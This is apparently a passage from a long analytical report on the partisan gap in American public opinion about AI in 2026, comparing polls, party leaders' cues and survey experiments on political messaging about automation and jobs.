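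### How wide the gap was in 2026

The widest recent party gap over AI itself, 24 points, comes from an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September 2026. In that poll, 53% of Democrats thought the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

Four months earlier, the same pollsters had found a gap of only 9 points, with 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans saying AI development was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026). The parties may have moved apart over the summer, but the difference between the questions could alone account for the change. "Very serious" counts only the strongest answer. If, for example, 75% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans thought the risks were at least somewhat serious, the gap on that measure would be 10 points, even though the gap in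 "very serious" answers is 24. Republicans could be almost as likely as Democrats to worry about AI, but worry less intensely.

The question about human extinction is better evidence of change because YouGov also has figures for 2023. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, nearly all of the 20-point change came from liberals, while conservatives stayed where they were. On Pew's question about daily life, by contrast, Republicans have moved more since 2023. Republicans seem to have become more comfortable with AI as an everyday tool without becoming less worried about human extinction.

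### What Trump and the Democrats told voters

Trump's position was fairly clear until the autumn of 2026. His administration favoured building AI quickly and with few rules. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. In September, leaders of several AI companies called for slower development so that regulation could catch up. Trump responded by attacking "doomers" online and, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity.

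Trump then held a summit with technology companies, argued that they should regulate themselves, and signed an executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". His tone softened in early November, when Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reported that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that two weeks later he told foreign leaders the US opposed any robust regulation. A Republican trying to follow Trump's lead could reasonably have adopted either position.

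Democrats gave their supporters even less guidance. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, says they agree that the issue is urgent but have no common plan. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent allied with the party, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to pause construction of new data centres, a much stronger position than most Democrats have taken. The proposal also divides voters by party less than its sponsors' politics might suggest, because most people in both parties who have a view don't want a data centre nearby.

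The midterm elections of November 2026 don't seem to have turned AI into a contest between the parties. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, notes that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. When both parties warn about the same things, supporters of both hear that AI is a problem, which gives them no reason to move further apart. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

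AI was a minor issue at the start of the campaign. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *NEW POLL*). Voters who rank an issue that low have little reason to find out where the parties stand on it.

### Which party voters trust on AI

Polls differ on which party voters prefer on AI. In an April 2026 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 51% preferred the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*, treats this as no clear advantage for either party. A New York Times/Siena poll published on 15 September had the Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%. Taken alone, these two results suggest the Republicans gained ground over the summer.

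Later polls make that unlikely. Two weeks after the Times poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gave the Democrats a 13-point lead on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from 22 September, also found a significant Democratic advantage. In early October, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, put the Democrats 9 points ahead.

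| Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, no difference or unsure | Democrats' share of those who chose a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | 3% | 53% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 42% | 29% | 29% | 59% |
| Navigator Research, October | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |

The polls offered different alternatives to choosing a party. Almost everyone in the Fox poll chose one, while 44% of Navigator's respondents said they trusted neither party or weren't sure. The last column excludes people who didn't choose a party, but the New York Times/Siena and Quinnipiac polls are still 10 points apart, so the answer options don't fully explain the differences between polls.

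Quinnipiac also does not seem to have interviewed a more Democratic set of voters. Both polls asked about the economy, immigration and the cost of living as well, and the Democrats' average lead on those issues was about 7 points in each poll. On AI, the two polls differ by 15 points. With about 1,000 voters in each, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 8 or 9 points.

The remaining possible explanations are the wording of the question, the events of those two weeks, and answers that voters made up on the spot. All three would matter most on an issue where people don't know what the parties stand for. In the Navigator survey, only 20% trusted neither party on immigration or weren't sure which to trust. The figure was 26% for jobs and the economy. Neither American party owns AI as an issue yet, and no party family does in the parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied.

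In the Times poll, the margin between the parties on the issue also varied widely by age and sex. Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30. They led by 14 among men and trailed by 6 among women.

Opinion of Trump's own performance is much clearer. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of how he handled AI. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 57% said in September that he had handled it poorly, up 7 points since March. Disapproving of Trump evidently doesn't automatically lead people to trust Democrats.

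### Could voters have switched parties?

The gap over concern could also have closed because worried Republicans became Democrats and unworried Democrats became Republicans. This sorting would not change the national share of people who are worried, and Pew found that share barely changed between 2023 and 2025, so the possibility is worth checking.

If 46 of 100 Democrats and 59 of 100 Republicans are concerned about AI, the gap is −13 points. Each time a concerned Republican and an unconcerned Democrat switch parties, the gap moves by 2 points, so seven such swaps would take it to +1. For switching to account for that change, 7% of each party's supporters would have had to join the other party within two years. All the Republicans who switched would have had to be concerned about AI, and all the Democrats unconcerned.

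Real switchers would be more mixed, since few people choose a party because of AI. If 70% of those leaving the Republicans and 50% of those leaving the Democrats were concerned, each swap would move the gap by an average of only 0.4 points. Closing the gap would take 35 swaps for every 100 supporters on each side, and producing the 29-point change in confidence in the government would take more than 70. Party switching did not happen on that scale, so most of the change must have come from people who kept their party and changed their minds.

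Pew could confirm this directly. It regularly surveys members of a standing panel, so some of the same people probably answered in both 2023 and 2025.

### A gap that changes sides with the president

If people trust AI more when their own party governs, the gap should depend on who is president. The earlier formula for parties in and out of office also applies to voters. If g is the effect of holding the presidency and b is the gap without that effect, the gap is b + g under a Republican president and b − g under a Democratic one. So b is the average of the gaps measured under Trump and Biden, and g is half the difference between them.

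| View | Gap under Biden | Gap under Trump | b | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | −13 | +1 | −6 | 7 |
| Little confidence in the government | −16 | +13 | −1.5 | 14.5 |
| Little confidence in companies | −1 | +12 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (liberals minus conservatives) | −3 | +17 | 7 | 10 |

For confidence in the government, b is close to zero. On this reading, Democrats and Republicans each doubt the other party's president but have no lasting disagreement about whether the federal government can regulate AI. The effect of the presidency is smaller on the other three questions, which don't mention the government. On the questions about companies and extinction, some of the gap would remain whoever was president.

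Two unknowns will always fit two measurements, so the table doesn't test the idea. The idea does predict that the gaps would move back towards the Biden column under the next Democratic president. The earlier data also provide some support for it. Between 2021 and 2023 the presidency didn't change hands, and the gap over concern stayed roughly the same while concern rose steeply.

AI also changed a great deal between the two columns, which weakens the calculation. If Democrats became more afraid of extinction because the systems became more capable, a Democratic president wouldn't reassure them, and the calculation wrongly attributes their added fear to the presidency.

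The thermostatic account, in which voters push back against current policy, fits less well. Trump loosened federal oversight of AI, so people who wanted some regulation, including Republicans, should have become less satisfied. Democrats lost confidence in the government as a regulator, but the share of Republicans with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61%. Republicans reacted as supporters of the new president rather than as people who had seen policy move away from what they wanted. A better test would be to ask people under both presidents whether the government should do more about AI.

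### Did Republicans follow Trump?

Navigator ran surveys just before and just after Trump's summit, which provide a natural test of party cues. In September 2026, 47% of Republicans had a favourable view of AI and 48% an unfavourable one. In the first days of October, the figures were 54% and 39%, so Republicans' net rating of AI rose by 16 points in a month.

The rating of the public as a whole rose by 10 points. If Republicans make up about 40% of adults, everyone else must have risen by about 6:

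0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 6 = 10.

Republicans therefore moved further than others, as we would expect if they were following Trump, but the rest of the country also became more favourable, which this would not explain. Part of the difference may be due to chance, since with 400 Republicans in each survey, the margin of error on a change in their net rating is about 13 points before accounting for weighting.

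The September figure is also unusual. Republicans' net rating was already +17 in December 2025, so the summit didn't make them keener on AI than they had been. The fall to −1 in between needs explaining. AI executives were calling for a slowdown in September. If those warnings caused the fall, Republicans listened to them despite Trump's hostility, and Trump's later support for the industry may have reassured them. His message can't have reached everybody, though, since 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit's executive order.

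Many Republicans don't know what Trump thinks about AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll summary that deserves some caution because it names no pollster, reports a mid-September survey of 1,007 likely voters. Asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first in AI, 42% of Republicans chose innovation, 28% chose safety and 30% weren't sure. In Zaller's terms, fewer than half had received the cue. While 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy. Most of the rest were unsure rather than opposed, so a clearer message could still win them over.

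Republicans will follow their president on AI only up to a point. In the UMass Poll, even the strongest supporters of Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement opposed a local data centre by 42% to 25%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest fall of any political group. Republicans were still the most trusting group, but the fall came while Trump was promoting the industry. Pew found that Republicans gained confidence in AI companies between 2024 and early 2026. The two findings could both be right if Republicans became more trusting after the 2024 election and less so during 2026.

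### What moved Democrats

Democratic leaders had no clear line on AI for their voters to follow, so Democrats may have been reacting against Trump instead. Research on trade and on the Dutch radical right found that people can move away from a position when an opposing party adopts it. This would explain why Democrats lost trust in the government so quickly, and why their opinion of Anthropic didn't fall as it did for other AI companies.

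The people who run the industry may have had a similar effect. In October, Elon Musk, the industry's best-known owner, had a net rating of +31 among Republicans and −20 among all Americans. If Republicans are 40% of the public, his rating among everyone else was about −54, a gap of 85 points. AI had a net rating of +15 among Republicans and, by the same calculation, about −8 among everyone else, a gap of 23 points. Opinion of AI is far less divided than opinion of Musk, so it could become more divided if more people associated AI with him. Most of the industry's other leaders are too little known to have much effect. Navigator found that 65% of Americans weren't familiar with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and 83% weren't familiar with Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

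Independents' views cast some doubt on the idea that hostility to Trump explains most of the Democrats' worry. If loyalty to the Democrats or dislike of Trump were the main reason for disliking AI, independents should fall between the parties. But in the April Fox poll, 64% of independents had an unfavourable opinion of AI, slightly more than the 61% of Democrats, while 53% of Republicans had a favourable one. An earlier Navigator survey found the same order, with net ratings of −8 among independents, +2 among Democrats and +17 among Republicans. Independents do fall between the parties on YouGov's question about very serious risks, but they are closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

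One interpretation is that Democrats now feel about AI much as independents do, and that Republicans are the exception because their president supports it. Independents are an imperfect comparison group because they differ from party supporters in age and interest in politics. But this interpretation fits Pew's finding that Republican concern fell after 2023, though the technology had not become obviously less worrying.

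Democrats' jobs may also have given them a reason to worry. Bloom and Makridis find that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to have jobs with high predicted exposure to AI. But that was presumably also true in 2021, when Democrats were much less concerned than Republicans. Exposure could explain the change only if Democrats began to see AI as a threat to those jobs instead of a help with them. Some probably did as the systems improved. In Pew's surveys, the share of all adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. But exposure can't explain why Republicans became less concerned, because AI was improving for them too.

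From January 2027, Democrats will control Congress while Trump remains president. If Democrats' distrust is mainly about the president, the party gap in confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI should stay as wide as it was in February 2026. If their distrust depends on which party makes the laws, the gap should start to narrow before the next presidential election.

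## What keeps the gap small

Leaders can widen the gap by taking opposing sides on AI, but they have little reason to unless it wins votes or rouses their supporters. Several findings suggest taking sides does little to achieve either.

### An experiment with three political statements

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024 to test how voters respond to politicians who campaign on AI. They preregistered the study by publicly filing their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results later.

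The researchers asked people about their politics and what they expected automation and AI to do to jobs. They then randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the effects uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue.

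Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave two reasons. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements, or refuse them all. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes significant at the 5% level.

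| Answer | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6* | +4.0* | +6.7* |
| Gives job losses as a reason | −2.9* | +5.5* | +12.1* |
| Would sign any petition | −3.0* | −3.5* | +0.8 |
| Would sign the optimistic petition | −1.3 | −3.4* | −0.9 |
| Would sign the balanced petition | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Would sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3* | −1.4 | +0.9 |

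The statements changed what people wanted from politicians, but none made people significantly more willing to sign a petition, and two made them less willing. A party that campaigned on AI might therefore change opinions without gaining any activists.

Battiston and colleagues also conclude that the statements reduced polarisation, which they measure as

4 × optimistic share × pessimistic share.

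The index is 1 if people split evenly between the two extremes and 0 if either extreme has no supporters. Before reading anything, about 16% of those who expressed a view on AI and jobs were optimistic and 52% were pessimistic, which gives an index of 0.33. About 3% of the sample later signed a petition on Change.org. Of these, 12% signed the optimistic petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 52% the balanced one, which gives an index of 0.17.

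Among people willing to sign a petition, the share choosing the balanced one rose by 6.1 points after the balanced statement and 3.9 points after the optimistic statement. But the share of all respondents who chose it hardly changed, as the table shows. Its share among signers rose mainly because fewer people chose the other two petitions, partly through moderation and partly because people lost interest.

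The index also can't measure the left-right gap, because its value would be the same whether the left signed all the pessimistic petitions and the right all the optimistic ones, or both sides signed the same mix.

### Did left and right react differently?

The researchers found no significant difference between left, centre and right in how people reacted. People's existing beliefs about AI mattered more. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the other two raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. If real campaigns work this way, they should bring people's views closer together. But part of the pattern may arise only because people who already mentioned job losses couldn't start doing so.

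The comparison by ideology isn't very precise. If the left, centre and right groups were equally large, the margin of error on the difference between how the left and the right reacted to the pessimistic statement would be about 6 points, which is nearly as large as the statement's overall effect.

Even identical reactions would keep the gap steady only if both sides heard the same message. Suppose left-wing voters hear only the pessimistic statement and right-wing voters hear only the optimistic one. Demand for intervention would rise by 6.7 points on the left and fall by 2.6 on the right, so the gap would grow by

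6.7 − (−2.6) = 9.3 points.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a debate heard by everyone does not have to divide voters, but much weaker evidence about a country where each side mostly hears its own leaders.

Any such effect may also need constant repetition to last. Follow-up interviews with 2,991 of the participants between December 2024 and January 2025 found no remaining difference between those who had read different statements. With about 750 people per group, the interviews could have missed a small lasting effect, but most of the original effect had probably disappeared.

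### Why parties gain little from AI

Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties avoid the issue. Populist parties do well when many voters hold extreme views that other parties ignore, but on AI most people seem to want some promotion and some protection. The optimistic message also has a small audience. In the follow-up survey, even people who chose the optimistic petition expected the other two to attract more signatures.

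Mainstream parties have a different problem, because the pessimistic statement made people want politicians to act but didn't raise support for redistribution or for constraints on big technology companies any more than the optimistic statement did. A social democrat could convince voters that AI threatens their jobs without persuading them to support higher unemployment benefits. The centre right does slightly better, since the optimistic statement raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points. But the balanced statement raised it by 3.6, so a party could get this benefit without dismissing people's worries.

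Parties also don't know who will gain or lose from AI. If a party campaigns on protecting accountants, and AI then makes accountants richer, the party will have annoyed employers for the sake of voters who no longer need its help.

The pessimistic statement did make some groups more willing to sign the pessimistic petition, by 7.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.2 points among people outside work, education and training. These groups probably overlap a good deal, because many people over 65 are retired. Older people tend to vote at high rates, so a party might find them worth pursuing. But the researchers examined many groups, so a few large effects could appear by chance.

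### What a fictitious politician can't show

The statements in the experiment did not come from real leaders or name a party, and 84% of respondents thought the survey had no political slant. In Zaller's terms, people had to decide whether to accept the message without knowing which side it came from. A left-wing voter who finds an anonymous optimist persuasive might reject the same words from Trump. The experiment therefore did not test how people respond to political leaders they support or oppose, which seems to be the mechanism most likely to widen the gap.

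People also read each statement only once, whereas a campaign repeats its message for months. Among the 8,846 people who made fewer than three mistakes on the questions about the text, the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by more than 6 points, about twice as much as in the full sample. Closer attention might therefore strengthen the effect, although careful readers may differ from others in ways that also affect their reactions.

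The fieldwork ended the day before the 2024 American presidential election. Since then, Trump has made AI part of his programme, and the American party gap has closed or reversed on several questions. The same statements might now remind people of a politician they love or hate, even if he isn't named.

The effects also differed between countries. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where the change wasn't statistically significant. The 8-point difference between Italy and Germany is larger than its margin of error of about 6 points. The optimistic statement clearly affected demand only in the United States, where it lowered it by 5.7 points. If each side heard only its own message, the gap would grow by 12 points in the United States and by about 5 in Germany.

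### Where American voters agree

American voters already share some views on AI, which gives their leaders less to fight over. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said the same about promoting innovation. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on all three.

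The parties differed more over the environment and foreign competition. Ortutay and Sanders add that Republicans put more weight on economic growth.

The next table combines responses to AP-NORC's question about the pace of AI with figures from two 2026 surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The gap is the Democratic share minus the Republican share.

| View | Month in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
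|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI will be bad for environmental protection | June–July | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Oppose new data centres in own area | June–July | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| AI will be bad for children's safety online | June–July | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | June–July | 74% | 65% | 9 |
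| AI will be bad for mental health | February–March | 52% | 46% | 6 |
| AI will be good for medical research | February–March | 57% | 57% | 0 |

The gap is wide on the environment, where the parties were already far apart, and narrow on medicine, mental health, privacy and children's safety. If a politician campaigned on protecting children from chatbots, majorities in both parties would support the idea, so the other party would have little to gain from opposing it.

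Majorities in both parties want more regulation, but the gap is still 22 points. Few people in either party think there is too much (8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans). The gap comes mostly from people who are satisfied with the current level, 31% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats. Some of those Republicans may trust a Republican government, and could want more rules under a Democratic president.

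Between the two Annenberg surveys, the parties moved in the same direction. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Both gaps shrank slightly, though the changes cover only four months and are small enough to be chance.

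Liking AI doesn't necessarily turn people against regulation either. In the first survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country wanted the government to do more, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. If Trump made Republicans keener on AI, many of them might still want it regulated.

Republicans and Democrats agree less about the speed of AI development than they seem to have done earlier in the year. In February, Bevan (2026) wrote in *To AI or Not To AI?* that the two parties held largely the same views on AI's progress. The party gap on whether AI was developing too fast was 9 points in YouGov's May poll and 22 in AP-NORC's September poll. Nearly all of the difference comes from Republicans, whose share saying "too fast" was 14 points lower in September. The polls came from different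 organisations, which may explain some of the change, but a difference this large is hard to reconcile with a reliably small gap.

### Agreeing to act but not on how

People can agree that the government should do something about AI while wanting it to do different things. In a May 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted to put the public interest first, a gap of 6 points. But about 60% of Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate regulation with other countries, while about 60% of Republicans wanted it to act alone. If the other 40% of Republicans favoured coordination, the gap on that question was

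60 − 40 = 20 points.

The European Parliament's vote on algorithmic management followed the same pattern, with broad support for the resolution but not for a binding law.

Americans also disagree about who should oversee AI, and some who want oversight don't want the government to provide it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

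In the Annenberg survey, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said the federal government should lead, and 15% in each party said the states should. Another 28% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans weren't sure. The gap is modest here partly because so many people are undecided. A specific bill would give them a reason to choose, and if they followed their party leaders, the gap could grow quickly.

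Most people currently have little faith in either party to provide that answer. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI, and roughly three in ten chose neither. But in a Fox News (2026) poll in April, nearly every respondent picked one of the two parties, and 84% of Republicans picked their own. Party loyalty on AI may be strong only when people have no way to avoid choosing.

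Concern about China could also divide the parties, but it hadn't clearly done so by the spring of 2026. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with little regulation or to impose strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Light regulation was the greater risk for 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats. The difference may be due to chance, but Republicans weren't much more willing than Democrats to give up rules to beat China.

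### Divisions within the left and the right

The right includes business-minded voters who want companies to adopt AI quickly and populists who distrust large technology companies. Trump has promoted the industry, while the conservative Institute for Family Studies wants AI companies to be liable for harm. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, whose figures The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, 33% of Republicans viewed AI positively and 33% negatively. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found Republicans divided over whether government policy would do so.

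Nationalism can lead people on the right to either support or oppose AI. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) argue that economic nationalists, who want their country to be self-sufficient, readily support limits on imports but hesitate to restrict automation if their own country is good at producing it, as the United States is. An American nationalist could oppose AI because it takes local jobs or support it because American companies lead the field.

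This reasoning suggests the divide on the right could be weaker in Europe. Where employers buy AI from American companies, limits on it would both protect workers and reduce dependence on a foreign supplier, so a European radical-right party could present them as patriotic. In parliament, however, radical-right parties have mostly called for investment, which could also reduce that dependence.

The left is also split between people who want to spread the benefits of AI and people who want to restrict it. Social democrats in parliament lean towards investment and the radical left towards regulation. Voters can divide similarly. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that in Canada, people who thought AI would complement workers were more likely to have voted for the centre-left Liberals. Those who thought it would replace workers were more likely to have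 voted for the New Democratic Party, which has close ties to unions.

These divisions hold down the average gap because worried and relaxed voters on each side partly offset each other. Suppose each side has two wings of equal size. On the left, 70% of one wing and 40% of the other are worried about AI, and on the right, 60% and 30% are. The averages are 55% on the left and 45% on the right, a gap of 10 points, although the two wings within each side are 30 points apart.

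If layoffs then raise worry by 20 points in the more worried wing of each side, both averages rise by 10 points and the gap stays at 10. If worry rises only in the left's more worried wing, the gap doubles to 20. A shock widens the gap only if it affects the two sides differently.

Internal divisions also make party leaders cautious, since a clear position on AI would upset part of their coalition. This may delay a split between the parties but doesn't rule one out. Both American parties were once divided internally over civil rights before they took opposing positions on it.

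### Is automation a weaker cause than offshoring?

*Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?* (Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues, 2024) tested in ten countries whether promising to protect workers from AI wins a politician as much support as promising to protect them from foreign competition. Each participant read an excerpt from a candidate's speech that promised to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changes in what consumers buy. The excerpts also varied in rhetoric, with some populist, some combining populism with ethnic nationalism, and some using neither.

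Support for protecting workers was lower when the threat was technology than when it was offshoring or changing demand. But every type of message appealed to workers who felt vulnerable to technology. A promise to protect workers from technology is therefore weaker with the general public but could still win over a worried minority, which might grow as AI improves.

Battiston and colleagues cite this research as evidence that such messages are also weaker for technology than for immigration. But the experiment didn't include immigration, so it can't support that comparison.

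*Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, by Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, offers one explanation for the difference. They surveyed 3,505 Americans in the winter of 2021–22 and compared reactions to layoffs caused by offshoring, technology and bankruptcy. When offshoring was the cause, people were more likely to want a leader who would break rules or use force than when technology was. According to McGill University, people expected politicians to act on layoffs from offshoring or automation, but not from bankruptcy. So people see job losses from automation as a political problem, but they are less drawn to a radical leader to solve it than they are with offshoring.

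Baccini and colleagues argue that offshoring gives politicians someone to blame, because foreign workers gain the jobs that Americans lose. Robots don't belong to a rival group. White Americans who thought offshoring mostly hurt other white people were especially likely to want a radical leader in response. The same belief about automation had no such effect.

The gap may also stay small because job losses from automation are often too gradual to attract much notice, and because people may think that technological change is unstoppable and so doubt promises to protect them from it. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) found evidence for something similar in American federal elections from 2000 to 2016. Turnout fell significantly in counties more exposed to industrial robots but not in those more exposed to import competition, although the two had comparable effects on incomes. In a survey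 experiment, the researchers traced the contrast to different beliefs about whether government intervention would work.

If people who lose from automation don't vote, parties have less reason to compete for them. The Democrats' reputation for supporting workers doesn't seem to overcome this problem. In *Technology threats to employment, issues and candidate and party preferences*, Heinrich and Witko found that this reputation won the party little support among Americans more exposed to automation.

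Most of this evidence concerns robots and older software, and generative AI may be easier to turn into a political fight. Its owners are rich and famous, so politicians could blame them as others blame foreign workers. Americans are already far more divided over Musk than over AI. Data centres also give people something visible to oppose, although so far opposition has risen in both parties. The pessimistic statement by Battiston and colleagues, which blamed "tech tycoons", didn't make people significantly more willing to sign a petition, but it didn't name any of the tycoons.
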